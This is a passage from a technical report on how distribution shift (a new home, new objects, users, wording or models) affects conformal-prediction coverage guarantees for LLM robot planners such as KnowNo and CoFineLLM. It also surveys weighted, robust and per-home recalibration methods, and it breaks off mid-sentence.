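In the example, the bound is 0.85 − 0.30, or 55%, while the true coverage is 70%. The bound is lower because it covers the worst case, in which the 30% of requests that changed from plain to ambiguous went from never failing to always failing. Their failure rate rose from 5% to 55%, which reduced coverage by 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 points.

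When all the calibration tasks come from one distribution and only the new task comes from another, the best-known formula in the paper gives a weaker guarantee than the direct comparison. The formula swaps the new task with each calibration task in turn and measures how much each swap changes the distribution of the whole sequence. For independent tasks at a distance d from the new one, each swap changes that distribution by at most 2d − d², which is 0.51 for d = 0.3, so the formula guarantees only about 34%. Barber and colleagues designed it for data that may drift throughout collection.

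Shifts can also raise coverage. For a robot calibrated for 85% coverage, a distance of 0.3 means only that coverage after the shift lies between 55% and 100%. Barber and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, nobody can predict whether coverage will rise or fall.

The bound is least useful for robots that need a very low failure rate. A distance of 0.05 raises the maximum failure rate from 15% to 20%, which the owner of a living-room robot might tolerate, but it also raises a maximum of 1% to 6%.

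A bigger practical problem is that nobody knows the distance. If the scene descriptions mention colour and every bowl in the new kitchen is blue, while none was blue during calibration, the distance between tasks involving bowls is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing for them, even though the LLM may treat blue bowls like any others. Barber and colleagues therefore also prove a stronger version that compares only the scores. If we record only whether each score passes the threshold, the distance in the worked example shrinks to 0.15 and the bound gives exactly 70%. But computing those scores requires labeled tasks from the new home, and anyone who has those can count the failures directly.

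The bound is more useful for thinking about slow change. If the tasks in a home move away from the calibration distribution by at most 0.001 a day, the guaranteed coverage is still 75% after 100 days. After a year it is below 50%, though the actual coverage may have barely changed.

### A new home

KnowNo's office kitchen has two closed drawers. Suppose the instruction in a calibration task is "Put the Coke in the drawer", and the LLM gives 0.65 to the top drawer and 0.30 to the other one. Both scores pass the 0.21 cut-off, so the robot asks the user which drawer they mean, and the task succeeds whichever it is.

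The robot then moves to a kitchen with four drawers. The LLM still gives the top one 0.50, and it gives each of the other three 0.15. Now only the top drawer passes, so the robot puts the Coke there without asking. If the user is equally likely to mean any of the drawers, the robot is wrong three times out of four, and coverage on these requests falls from 100% to 25%. The help rate on them falls from 100% to zero, which the owner might mistake for an improvement.

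Clutter can have a similar effect. With a dozen objects on the counter instead of three, the LLM's four candidates are less likely to include the right action. When they don't, the correct answer is "an option not listed here", and the LLM has to give that option at least 0.21. Calibrating on three-object counters doesn't ensure that it will.

Moving the robot to a new setting can also reduce success without changing any score. For example, an unfamiliar drawer handle could make more of the robot's movements fail while the prediction sets stayed as good as before.

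### New objects

Most new objects probably do little harm. If a household drinks ginger beer instead of Coke, "Bring me a ginger beer" is about as easy for an LLM as "Bring me a Coke". The proof no longer covers the task, since ginger beer never appeared in calibration, but the score is likely to stay low.

New objects can void the guarantee when the right action depends on a property missing from the scene description. Suppose a new kitchen has a plastic bowl and a ceramic bowl with a metallic rim, and the detector reports the second one as "ceramic bowl". Asked to heat some soup, the LLM may give 0.90 to microwaving the ceramic bowl and 0.05 to microwaving the plastic one. The correct action then has a nonconformity score of 0.95, and the robot damages the microwave without asking for help. Rewording the request wouldn't help, because the text given to the LLM doesn't mention the rim. Ren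 and colleagues name this as the main limitation of KnowNo, whose guarantee assumes that the text fully describes the relevant objects.

### New wording or a new language

KnowNo's help rates in the table-top task varied widely with the wording of the instruction, from 18% for loose attributes to 69% for directions and 79% for numbers. Ren and colleagues calibrated each setting separately, so these figures don't show a loss of coverage, but they do suggest what would happen if someone used one setting's threshold in another. When an instruction calls a bowl a "receptacle", the LLM can usually work out what it means, so it tends to give the right action high confidence, and calibration produces a strict cut-off, say 0.50. If a user then asks for a block to be put "next to" a bowl, there are four possible positions, and the instruction doesn't specify which. If the LLM gives each one 0.25,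 all four fall below the cut-off, so the prediction set is empty and the task fails.

Simple Set, KnowNo's uncalibrated baseline, provides some indirect evidence. It applied the same rule in all three settings, and Ren and colleagues report that the baselines missed the target by more as the instructions became more ambiguous. A threshold that nobody updates is also a fixed rule, so it could miss the target in the same way.

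A change of language may affect scores in two ways. An LLM trained mostly on English might assign less confidence to the right action when the instruction is in a language such as Icelandic. Translation can also create ambiguity that the calibration set never contained. In German, "Schale" means both a bowl and the peel of a fruit, so a request to throw away the "Schale" is ambiguous when an orange peel is lying next to a bowl. English has a separate word for each. Whether such cases are common enough to matter depends on the household and the model, and an owner can't find out by testing the robot in English.

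### A new user

In KnowNo's toy-food task, food the user likes goes on a blue plate and the rest on a green one. The preferences listed in the prompt don't mention donuts. Suppose the user is a healthy eater who dislikes donuts, and the LLM guesses this correctly, with a confidence of 0.90 for the green plate and 0.05 for the blue one. The score for that step is 0.10.

Now a second person moves in who loves donuts, and nobody edits the prompt. The scene, the instruction and the LLM's confidences are the same as before, but the right answer is now the blue plate and the score is 0.95. A monitor that checked only the robot's inputs would detect no change.

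Switching to a user with different tastes differs from most other shifts because it changes how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input. In a covariate shift, inputs become more or less common but these probabilities stay the same, as some methods for adjusting a threshold require.

Small disagreements can spoil many tasks, because one wrong step is enough for a failure. The first user likes 14 of the 28 toys and dislikes the other 14. Suppose the second user disagrees about two of each, and the scenes stay the same. At least one of these four toys is then on the table in 38% of scenes:

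1 − (12/14) × (12 × 11)/(14 × 13) = 0.38.

If the robot sorts all four toys by the old preferences without asking, every one of those tasks fails, while the target in this experiment allowed 25% to fail. The guarantee would not hold after a change from one person to another, even if the two agreed about 24 of 28 foods.

### Users who choose what to hand over

The tasks can change even when the user stays the same. After a month with a robot, a user learns what it does well and may start giving it some jobs and doing others themselves.

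Suppose a resident used to give the robot 100 tasks a month, 80 plain and 20 ambiguous, with the same failure rates as in the worked example. The resident finds that plain tasks such as fetching a drink are quicker without the robot, and now does 60 of them personally. The robot gets 20 tasks of each kind and fails on 30% of them. The resident may well be happier with it, because it makes 12 mistakes a month instead of 15, but its success rate has fallen from the promised 85% to 70%.

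Other habits make the tasks easier. A cautious resident might give the robot only plain requests, which would reduce the failure rate to 5%. One who is tired of being asked which drawer they mean might start specifying it. Both habits raise coverage, and the second also reduces the number of questions the robot asks.

Barber and colleagues describe a similar selection problem in election forecasting. The first counties to report aren't a random sample, since time zone and size affect when a county reports. A forecast calibrated on the early counties therefore has no guarantee for the rest. In a home, the robot's own behaviour can influence the selection, so the tasks may keep changing for as long as the resident keeps learning.

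### A new model, prompt or detector

Replacing the detector, the prompt or the LLM voids the guarantee even if the tasks stay the same, because the threshold was computed from the previous software's scores.

KnowNo's run with GPT-3.5 met the target by asking for more help, and Ren and colleagues cite it as evidence that the guarantee is robust to the choice of LLM. This result presumably depends on recalibration, because the guarantee requires a threshold computed from GPT-3.5's own scores. The run doesn't show whether the guarantee would hold with the threshold from the earlier model, PaLM-2L.

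Keeping the old cut-off would have been risky because GPT-3.5 was also biased against the letters A and B. With five shuffled options and only one correct, the correct option is labelled A or B in 40% of tasks. If the bias pushed GPT-3.5's confidence in the correct option below the old cut-off in half of those tasks, coverage would be at most 80%.

Variants of one model can differ too. An instruction-tuned version of PaLM-2L produced prediction sets averaging 1.86 options, compared with 2.22 for the original, at the same help rate. If the LLM runs on a provider's server, the provider can make this kind of update without the robot's owner doing anything.

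Coverage can fall even when the new LLM is more accurate on its own. Suppose the old LLM ranks the right action first on 70% of tasks and second, with a confidence above the cut-off, on another 15%. Coverage is 85%. The new LLM ranks the right action first on 80% of tasks, but it puts so much confidence on its first choice that the right action gets less than 0.05 on the other 20%. Under the old cut-off, coverage falls to 80% and the robot almost never asks for help, so the robot and person together do worse than before.

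Wang and colleagues saw extreme overconfidence of this kind in Gemma3-1B, a small LLM, before they fine-tuned it for CoFineLLM. It gave high confidence to a wrong action on every validation question. With a threshold calibrated for this model, the planner put all six actions in every prediction set and asked for help at every step, which was annoying but safe. If somebody accidentally used the fine-tuned version's threshold with the original model, the robot would probably act on the model's mistakes.

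Even swapping one worked example in the prompt for another may change the scores of tasks unrelated to either example. KnowNo's Ensemble Set baseline asks the LLM each question 20 times with different worked examples in the prompt and counts how often the LLM picks each option. This measures uncertainty only because the answer sometimes depends on the examples.

A new object detector changes the scene descriptions. If it labels the peanut butter in the toy-food task as a meat patty, which the user dislikes, the LLM may confidently choose the wrong plate. A more capable detector can also cause a shift. If it reports every object in the room instead of the three on the counter, the LLM has far more actions to choose from than it had during calibration.

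### Tests in which coverage fell

In the closest test to KnowNo's method, Lin and colleagues used multiple-choice exam questions from 17 subjects, with six answer options per question and the same scoring method as KnowNo. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of subjects, with 16 open LLMs and a 90% coverage target. For every LLM, the coverage of standard conformal prediction fell well below 90% on some pairs. For several LLMs, it missed the target on more than half of the pairs.

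Other pairs kept their coverage. This fits the rule about scores, since calibrating on a hard subject and testing on an easy one should make high scores rarer. Several of the LLMs, such as Llama-2 and Falcon, are now old, but a stronger model wouldn't necessarily help. Its scores and threshold would both be lower, and coverage would still depend on how much harder the test subject was than the calibration subject.

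The exam-question results show that this way of calibrating an LLM can fail under distribution shift, but they don't measure how far a household robot would fall short of its guarantee. Exam questions involve no user with a hidden goal, and a change of academic subject may be a larger shift than a move from one kitchen to another.

Barber and colleagues tested sudden and gradual changes on numerical data. In one simulation, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed abruptly twice over 2,000 observations. In another, it changed slightly at every observation. They also predicted how much electricity two Australian states exchanged over two and a half years, then repeated the analysis after shuffling the data to make it exchangeable. The table shows their results for ordinary conformal prediction and the results of CoFineLLM's test in a new grid world.

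| Test | Target | Coverage without the shift | Coverage with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, sudden changes | 90% | 90.0% | 83.5% |
| Simulation, gradual change | 90% | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| Electricity in Australia | 90% | 89.9% (shuffled) | 85.2% |
| CoFineLLM, new grid world | 95% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| CoFineLLM's baseline, new grid world | 95% | 98.7% | 95.1% |

The averages understate how far coverage fell in the worst periods. In the simulation with sudden changes, coverage dropped steeply after each change, and the 83.5% average also includes the time before the first one. On the electricity data, coverage fell in the middle of the period, when the exchange between the states was noisier, and later recovered, so an owner who checked only the first and last months would have missed the drop.

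The software in these tests also added each new observation to its data and recomputed its predictions, so it could adjust to changes in a way that a robot with a fixed threshold cannot.

### The planner that kept its coverage

CoFineLLM is the only robot planner in the table, and its coverage held. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned and calibrated it on the six-by-six grid world of keys, balls, boxes and doors, then tested it on 80 missions in a three-by-five grid world of traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. The four kinds of mission stayed the same, so "put the yellow ball next to the red key" became "put the fire hydrant next to the red car". The baseline was the same LLM with ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't penalise large prediction sets.

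Both planners stayed above 95% without recalibration, and Wang and colleagues conclude that coverage survived the shift. That is true of the 80 missions, but for several reasons it may not hold under other shifts.

The baseline's 95.1% corresponds to about four failures in 80 missions, which is compatible with a true coverage between roughly 88% and 99%. With so few missions, the rise in its failure rate from 1.3% to 4.9% could be chance. The three-point gap between the planners amounts to only two or three missions, so it is weak evidence that CoFineLLM's training makes a planner more robust.

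The new world was also easier in one important way, because its floor was smaller. Two cells picked at random are on average 2.7 steps apart there, compared with 4 in the old world. Shorter missions tend to have lower scores, because only the worst step counts. Consistent with this, CoFineLLM finished 71.7% of missions without help in the new world, up from 49.8% in the old one, and the baseline improved from 41.2% to 58.9%. The new objects may have raised some scores while the shorter distances lowered others, and the test can't separate the two effects.

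Finally, both planners started well above their 95% target, at 98.7%. In the original grid world, CoFineLLM still completed 97% of missions correctly when Wang and colleagues lowered the target to 85%. One likely reason for such margins is that a robot can often reach a ball by several routes, so an action that differs from the labeled one does not necessarily make the mission fail. In that case, a shift could push many more scores above the threshold before the measured success rate fell below the target.

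The result is still a useful example of a planner whose success rate held up after its guarantee was void. New object names alone evidently don't have to ruin a planner. Measuring their effect would require one test that changes only the objects and keeps the floor at six by six, and another that keeps the objects and enlarges the floor, with several hundred missions in each. A kitchen with four drawers or a resident who loves donuts would test something different, because CoFineLLM's missions specify exactly what the user wants.

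## Adjusting the threshold when the shift is known or bounded

An owner who moves a robot to a new kitchen may be able to reuse the old labels instead of labeling another 400 tasks. The old labels can still give a valid threshold if the owner knows how the mix of tasks has changed, or can put a limit on the change. A log of unlabeled requests from the new home is often enough to work out the new mix, but a limit on the change is much harder to justify.

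### Weighting the old tasks

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* introduced weighted conformal prediction, which counts an old task more heavily if tasks like it are more common in the new home:

weight = (probability of the task in the new home) / (probability of the task in the calibration distribution)

In the earlier example, the calibration distribution has 80% plain and 20% ambiguous requests, and the new home has 50% of each. Plain tasks get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and ambiguous ones get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. In a calibration set with 320 plain tasks and 80 ambiguous ones, each type then has a total weight of 200, which matches the even split in the new home.

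At an 85% target, the software finds the threshold in three steps:

1. Add up the weights of all the calibration tasks and the weight of the new task, whose unknown score counts as infinite. If the new task is ambiguous, the total is 400 + 2.5 = 402.5.
2. Take 85% of the total, which is 342.1.
3. Go through the calibration scores from lowest to highest, adding up their weights, until the sum reaches 342.1. The score at that point is the threshold.

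With all weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary formula.

If 5% of plain tasks and 55% of ambiguous tasks fail, about 16 plain and 44 ambiguous calibration tasks score above the old threshold. Their combined weight is 16 × 0.625 + 44 × 2.5 = 120, or 30% of 400, which is the failure rate in the new home. The calculation needs no labels from that home. To bring failures back to 15%, the threshold has to rise until the tasks above it weigh less than 58 in total. If 4 plain and 22 ambiguous tasks remain above it, the threshold is the 374th smallest score instead of the 341st.

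The usual marginal guarantee then holds for tasks from the new home, provided that the weights are correct and the shift is purely a covariate shift. Weighting by type also assumes that nothing has changed within a type, so plain requests in the new home must resemble the old ones.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* discusses a similar shortcut for two hospitals. One wants predictions for its patients but won't reveal which of them have a sensitive attribute, so it shares only the fraction who do. A household could likewise report that half of its requests are ambiguous without sharing the requests. If the robot can't tell a new task's type, it can give every new task the larger weight, 2.5, because increasing a new task's weight can only raise the threshold.

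The estimated share of ambiguous requests may be slightly wrong, since an estimate from 50 logged requests has a standard error of about seven percentage points. If 60% of requests were really ambiguous, the threshold in the example would fail on about 17% of tasks, which is close enough to the target for most purposes.

Weighting also makes the calibration set less informative, because a few tasks now have a large influence. A common rule of thumb gives the effective number of tasks:

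effective number = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 400² / 625 = 256.

The standard deviation of actual coverage around the target therefore rises from about 1.8 percentage points to 2.2.

If the robot can recognise whether a request is plain or ambiguous, using a separate threshold for each type is simpler, because the thresholds stay valid whatever the mix of requests.

### Weights from a classifier

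Often no single variable describes how two homes differ. The designer can then train a classifier to tell old tasks from new ones, using only scenes and instructions. If it gives a calibration task a probability p of coming from the new home, the task's weight is p/(1 − p). A task with p = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, and one with p = 0.2 gets 0.25. (Multiplying all the weights by the same number makes no difference.)

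*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* reports a test on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. The researchers created a shift by resampling the test data so that some wing sections and conditions became more common. They repeated this for 5,000 random splits of the data, with a 90% target:

| Method | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| Ordinary threshold, no shift | 90.2% |
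| Ordinary threshold, with the shift | 82.2% |
| Weighted, true weights | 90.8% |
| Weighted, weights from logistic regression | 91.0% |
| Weighted, weights from random forests | 91.0% |

Coverage varied more between splits with weighting, and the smaller effective number of tasks fully explained the increase.

These results are encouraging, but the data had only five input variables, while scene descriptions and instructions can vary in far more ways. Even with five variables, the random forest sometimes assigned a probability of 1 to a point having come from the shifted data. That would have made the point's weight infinite, so the researchers kept the probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99.

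A task that could never have occurred in the old distribution should get an infinite weight. If no calibration kitchen had four drawers, the calibration set has no four-drawer task to count more heavily. The method fails safely if the software gives the new task a large enough weight. When the calibration weights add up to 400, a new task with a weight above about 70 puts more than 15% of the total weight at an infinite score, so every option passes and the robot asks for help. A classifier that has learned to ignore drawers would give the same task an ordinary weight, and the robot might open the wrong drawer without asking.

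Weighting also can't correct for people who mean different things by the same words. When the housemate who loves donuts moves in, every weight is still 1, so the threshold doesn't change.

### A version for language models

Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction (DS-CP), the method that Lin and colleagues propose, adapts weighting to the long and varied prompts of LLMs. It takes labeled calibration prompts and a batch of unlabeled prompts from the new domain, and works as follows:

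1. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. Lin and colleagues used a small model that produces 384 numbers per prompt.
2. A classifier learns to tell the old lists from the new ones, and its probabilities give each calibration prompt a weight.
3. The software computes a weighted threshold, but replaces the new prompt's own weight with the largest weight of any calibration prompt.

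In the published algorithm, the weights depend on the whole batch of new prompts, and every prompt in the batch gets the same threshold. The paper's abstract instead describes the weights as depending on how close a calibration prompt is to the test prompt.

The replacement in step 3 prevents a single unusual prompt from making the threshold infinite. With an 85% target, the threshold is always finite if the effective number of calibration prompts is at least 33. The replacement makes the prediction sets more useful in an exam but removes a safeguard for a robot. Under ordinary weighting, a request unlike anything in the calibration set could make the robot ask for help, whereas DS-CP treats it like any other request in the batch.

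Lin and colleagues prove a lower limit on coverage instead of the full target. If the scores depend only on each prompt's own embedding and are otherwise independent, the limit is

coverage ≥ (1 − ε) − 2 × (average difference in scores).

The last term is the weighted average, over the calibration prompts, of the total variation distance between each old prompt's score distribution and the new prompt's. With a 90% target and an average distance of 0.05, coverage is at least 80%. Nobody can calculate this lower limit from unlabeled prompts, because the new scores depend on the right answers. The limit can also be far below the actual coverage, since easy and hard prompts have different score distributions even without a shift.

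On the pairs of exam subjects described earlier, DS-CP had higher median coverage than the ordinary method for every LLM, and far fewer pairs fell well below the 90% target, though some still missed it. Coverage improved most where the ordinary method had fallen furthest short, and changed little where that method had already met the target. This suggests that DS-CP does more than enlarge every prediction set, although the sets did get modestly larger on average.

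Lin and colleagues tested only language models answering multiple-choice questions, not robots. DS-CP would be easy to try on KnowNo because both use the same score. The biggest doubt is whether the embeddings would capture the differences that matter to a robot. A general-purpose embedding model may place "plastic bowl" and "metal bowl" close together because their meanings are similar, yet the difference determines which one belongs in the microwave.

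### Preparing for the worst shift within a distance

Robust conformal prediction needs no data from the new home. The designer states how far the new distribution could be from the old one, and the method raises the threshold enough to keep the promised coverage for every distribution within that distance. Wang and colleagues mention this in a remark in their S-ATLAS paper as a way to relax their assumption that calibration and test missions are drawn independently from one distribution. They don't suggest in that remark how large the distance should be for a robot team.

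The version they cite comes from Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, and measures distance with an f-divergence. This is a family of measures based on the same ratios of new to old probabilities that serve as weights in weighted conformal prediction. One member is

divergence = ½ × average of (weight − 1)²,

where the average is over the old distribution. The change from 20% to 50% ambiguous requests has a divergence of ½ × (0.8 × 0.375² + 0.2 × 1.5²), or 0.28.

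Suppose a threshold covers a share β of the old tasks. For any new distribution with a divergence of at most ρ, it covers at least

β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)).

With β = 0.85 and ρ = 0.28, the expression equals only 0.58. To promise 85% in the new home, the designer has to calibrate with β = 0.973 instead, which raises the expression to 0.85. With 400 tasks, the threshold becomes the 390th smallest score.

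The 390th score is much more cautious than the 374th, which was enough for the same shift in the weighted example. An owner who knows that ambiguous requests have become more common can account for that change alone, while the robust method has to cover any change of the same size, including one that makes the hardest tasks more common.

With the earlier total variation bound, the designer simply adds the distance to the target. The table shows the target a designer has to use in calibration to promise 85%, starting from 20% ambiguous requests:

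| Ambiguous requests in the new home | Total variation distance | Target using total variation | Divergence | Target using divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.05 | 90% | 0.008 | 88.9% |
| 30% | 0.10 | 95% | 0.031 | 91.8% |
| 40% | 0.20 | Impossible | 0.125 | 95.4% |
| 50% | 0.30 | Impossible | 0.281 | 97.3% |

"Impossible" means that the target would exceed 100%, so the robot would have to ask about everything.

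The extra caution applies in every home, including those just like the calibration homes. Raising the target from 85% to 95% made CoFineLLM's fine-tuned planner ask for help nearly ten times as often. A manufacturer that prepared all its robots for a home where 40% of requests are ambiguous could expect about the same increase if its planner behaved similarly.

In return, the guarantee doesn't depend on why the scores changed. Cauchois and colleagues assume only that the distribution of scores stays within the stated divergence, so new objects, new wording and a new user are all allowed. But such changes can easily be too big. The housemate's tastes in the toy-food task could amount to a total variation distance of 0.38, more than the 25% error allowance in that experiment.

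### Small changes everywhere and large changes somewhere

A new home may slightly change the LLM's confidence on every task and completely change a few tasks. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, allow for both. In their model, every score can move by up to a, and a share ρ of the tasks can also be replaced by anything at all. The worst case has an exact formula:

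new threshold = (old score quantile at 1 − ε + ρ) + a

With ρ = 0, only the small changes remain, and with a = 0, the formula is the total variation method.

For the 19 invented scores from the start, with a target of 85%, ρ = 0.05 and a = 0.05, the designer calibrates for 90%, which selects the 18th score, 0.86, and then adds 0.05. The threshold rises from 0.79 to 0.91, so the confidence cut-off falls from 0.21 to 0.09. In the microwave scenario, the same two bowls pass, so the robot asks the same question. But if the LLM gives 0.80 to the right action and 0.15 to a wrong one, the robot now asks for help, whereas it would have acted alone under the old cut-off.

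Unlike a bound on the f-divergence between task distributions, this model allows tasks that were impossible in the old distribution. The method still fails when ρ exceeds the error allowance, here 15%, because in the worst case all the replaced tasks could fall above any threshold.

Aolaritei and colleagues also show how to convert a limit on changes to the inputs into a limit on changes to the scores. This requires a known maximum rate at which the score can change with the input. Nobody has a useful maximum for an LLM, since replacing "plastic" with "metal" is a small edit that may reverse the right answer, so a designer would have to set a and ρ directly on the scores. The paper's experiments used three sets of images, including one with real changes between wildlife cameras, so they don't help much in choosing values for a robot.

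### Choosing a distance for a new home

How much robust conformal prediction adjusts the threshold depends on the assumed distance between the calibration and deployment distributions, and moving a robot to a new home doesn't supply that number. Even a careful copy of a data set can differ from the original, and two families' kitchens have much less in common than a data set and its copy. Cauchois and colleagues cite a study in which researchers built new test sets for two image benchmarks by following the original procedures. Published models lost between 3% and 15% of their accuracy on one, and more than 11% on the other.

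Cauchois and colleagues suggest estimating the distance from variation within the calibration data. Their procedure searches for regions of the data that each contain at least a minimum share of the examples and have unusually high scores. It raises the threshold until coverage reaches the target in most of these regions, then converts the new threshold into a distance. They call the approach well motivated but heuristic.

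For a robot, the regions could be types of request or levels of clutter. If the designer requires 85% coverage for every type that makes up at least a tenth of the calibration set, the threshold will also give 85% coverage in a home with any mixture of those types. But this method can't account for types missing from the calibration set, so a set with only two-drawer kitchens can't be used to estimate how much worse the planner would do with four drawers.

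A designer with data from several homes can estimate a bound on the shift from the largest distance between them, but the estimate is noisy. With 20 tasks per home, the share of scores above a given threshold has a standard error of about eight percentage points, more than half the allowed error rate of 15%. If the new home resembles a random draw from the same population of homes, hierarchical conformal prediction gives an average guarantee without measuring any distances.

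Labeled tasks from the new home itself could reveal the distance, but they could also provide a new threshold directly.

Underestimating the distance lowers the guaranteed coverage gradually. Suppose the designer uses the divergence method to prepare for 30% ambiguous requests, and the home turns out to have 40%. The guaranteed coverage falls from 85% to about 78%. The distance therefore works best as a safety margin that the designer chooses and publishes. An owner can check a claim like "85% in homes with up to 30% ambiguous requests, if nothing else differs", but not "85% in homes within a divergence of 0.031".

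### Generated scores for a changing road

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, reduce the distance by first generating calibration data that resembles the new conditions. Their robot is a simulated vehicle that must avoid moving obstacles. It predicts where they will go, draws a safety region around each prediction, and plans a path outside the regions. Conformal prediction sets the size of the regions from past prediction errors, but the errors grow or shrink when the obstacles behave differently.

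The method assumes that a measurable quantity, which Rahaman and colleagues call a nuisance parameter, describes the current conditions. Rahaman and colleagues give traffic density and road visibility as examples. It has three stages:

1. Before deployment, a diffusion model (a generative model that turns random noise into realistic samples) learns how prediction errors vary with the nuisance parameter.
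2. In use, the vehicle measures the parameter, and the diffusion model generates hundreds of artificial errors for that value. The software combines them into scores and computes a threshold.
3. Robust conformal prediction enlarges the threshold to allow for the difference between the generated scores and real ones.

The distance in stage 3 therefore measures how good the generator is, not how far the new conditions are from the old ones. It can be much smaller than the distance between the old and new conditions, which keeps the safety regions small enough for the vehicle to get past.

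The tests took place in a simulated two-lane corridor with two obstacles. In ten environments, the obstacles moved slightly faster than in the original calibration data and headed for goals progressively further to the side. The nuisance parameter was their average sideways speed over a short initial period. The diffusion model trained on five of the environments, and the other five were new to it. Rahaman and colleagues compared four ways of setting the regions, with a target of 90%:

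| Calibration data | Allowance for error in the generator | Result when the vehicle planned its path only once |
|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | None | Frequent safety violations |
| Generated for the measured conditions | None | Some safety violations |
| Generated for the measured conditions | Estimated from test data | Near-perfect safety, 90% coverage met in all ten environments |
| Generated for the measured conditions | Calculated from a mathematical bound | Near-perfect safety, 90% coverage met in all ten environments |

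When the vehicle kept replanning, it had fewer collisions even where coverage was poor, because it could react when an obstacle left its predicted region.

The second row matters most for anyone thinking of calibrating on synthetic tasks alone. The vehicle still needed the robust correction even though the generated scores were close to the real ones.

The experiments mostly tested the generator's ability to interpolate, since four of the five new environments had goals between those of two training environments. The correction also needs real data. For conditions without any, Rahaman and colleagues pool data from the most similar conditions they have seen. This is reasonable but doesn't guarantee that the resulting distance is large enough. Planning with 500 to 1,000 generated samples took up to half a second per step, compared with 42 milliseconds without them. Rahaman and colleagues consider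 this fast enough for real-time use, but the simulation advances in steps of an eighth of a second. A household robot deciding whether to ask a question could easily wait half a second.

Part of the idea could also apply to spoken instructions. The number of objects on the counter is a good candidate for a nuisance parameter, because the robot can count them before it plans. A designer could collect scores for counters with 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 objects, and a generator could fill in the values in between. Labeling 400 tasks at each of these five levels would take seven and a half hours at KnowNo's speed for single-step tasks. The number of drawers would work the same way.

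A user's intent is much harder to capture in a parameter. A vehicle can observe where an obstacle went shortly after predicting its path, so it can measure its errors without a labeler. A household robot that acts without asking may get no such feedback. A generator, perhaps using an LLM, could produce plausible instructions for a new home, but someone would still have to supply the goals behind them. Rahaman and colleagues did not test instructions, and their method seems better suited to changes in the kitchen than to changes in its users.

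## Recalibrating for each home or user

When a robot gets a new user, its old labels may describe someone else's wishes. New labels can correct this, but reweighting can't. Ren and colleagues propose collecting new labels in the home with the robot's user, but they don't say how a household would do this.

### Calibrating in one home

One workable procedure has five steps:

1. Decide what counts as the same environment. For S-ATLAS, Wang and colleagues describe a scenario by the number of robots, their skills, the mission, the time allowed and the surroundings. A household should add its users and the versions of the LLM, prompt and detector.
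2. Collect requests. For a few weeks, the residents write down everything they would ask the robot to do, in the words they would use, and note which objects were in view.
3. Draw tasks at random from this list, recreate each scene and run the frozen planner. The resident who made the request then marks the right option.
4. Compute the threshold with the fixed-set formula. At an 85% target with δ = 0.01, it is the highest score with 29 tasks and the 94th of 100.
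5. Write down the promise and when it expires.

The first step allows for some variation. If the robot worked in both the kitchen and the laundry room while the residents made their list, it can keep working in both. A room it never entered counts as a new condition, and so does a large change in how often it works in each room.

Random draws matter because requests made close together tend to be similar. Barber gives draws without replacement from any set as an example of exchangeable data, so the marginal guarantee holds for the requests left on the list. It extends to next month's requests only if the household's habits stay much the same. A list made over one rainy weekend would be a poor start because it may not reflect what the household usually asks for.

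The written promise might read: "We are 99% confident that the prediction sets contain the right action for at least 85% of the requests that the two current residents make in this kitchen, with planner version 3. This promise expires when a resident, the kitchen or the planner changes, or after six months, whichever comes first." The six-month limit is a judgement. Mathematically, the guarantee holds for as long as the distribution stays the same, but few households stay the same for years.

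A quicker way to collect labels is for the robot to ask about every task until it has a local threshold, as it would with an infinite threshold. Answers to a robot's questions are normally a biased sample, but here every task gets a label because the robot never acts alone. At 20 tasks a day, 29 labels take a day and a half and 400 take 20 days. However, a day and a half covers very little of what a household does, and people may ask for less while the robot questions them about every task.

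### Local, pooled and group thresholds

A manufacturer with robots in 100 homes could repeat this procedure in every home or share labels between them. The main choices are:

| Source of the threshold | Where the 85% holds | Labels needed in a new home | Effect on questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local tasks only | In that home | At least 29 | Fits the home, but a small set adds many questions |
| One pooled set from many homes | On average over all homes | None | Too many in easy homes, too few in hard ones |
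| One set for each group of similar homes | On average over each group | None | Fits the group |
| Old tasks mixed with a few local ones | Nowhere in particular | A few | Almost the same as with the old tasks alone |

Suppose that robots using one pooled threshold fail on 10% of tasks in 80 tidy homes and 35% in 20 cluttered ones. The failure rate averaged across all 100 homes is 15%, so a manufacturer that promised an average of at most 15% has kept its promise, even though the rate in cluttered homes is more than twice that.

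Mondrian conformal prediction solves this by giving each group its own threshold. The rank argument then applies within each group, so a task from a new cluttered home is ranked only against tasks from other cluttered homes. In this example, the threshold would rise in cluttered homes and fall in tidy ones, so the robots would ask more questions where they make more mistakes. With hierarchical conformal prediction (HCP) in each group, 20 tasks from each of 20 homes give a guarantee for the average home in that group. Two groups need 800 labels in total, regardless of how many robots the manufacturer sells.

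The manufacturer has to define the groups by something it can observe before it computes any scores, such as the number of drawers, the language or the number of residents. If it grouped the lowest-scoring homes as "easy" instead, some of them would have low scores by luck, and the group's threshold would be too low for the next home. Very narrow groups are also impractical, because HCP needs at least six homes in each at an 85% target.

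The same method can protect people who share a robot. If one resident makes 80% of the requests and gets 90% coverage, the other can get as little as 65% while the household average stays at 85%. Separate thresholds would fix this if the robot can tell who is speaking and each resident labels at least 29 tasks.

Adding a few local tasks to a large old set achieves very little. Suppose there are 400 old tasks and 29 local ones, and scores above any high threshold are twice as common in the new home. The old threshold would cover 70% of the home's tasks, and the threshold from the combined set would cover only about 72%, because local tasks make up 7% of that set.

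Old tasks are more useful as worked examples in the planner's prompt than as calibration data, with the threshold computed from the local tasks alone. A cautious owner can also compute a second threshold using the old tasks and take the higher of the two. Raising a threshold never removes an option from a prediction set, so coverage is at least what the local tasks guarantee, although the robot may ask for help more often.

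### The cost for a fleet

Ren and colleagues' figure for multi-step tasks works out at 36 seconds a label. For a fleet of 100 homes with local thresholds, this gives:

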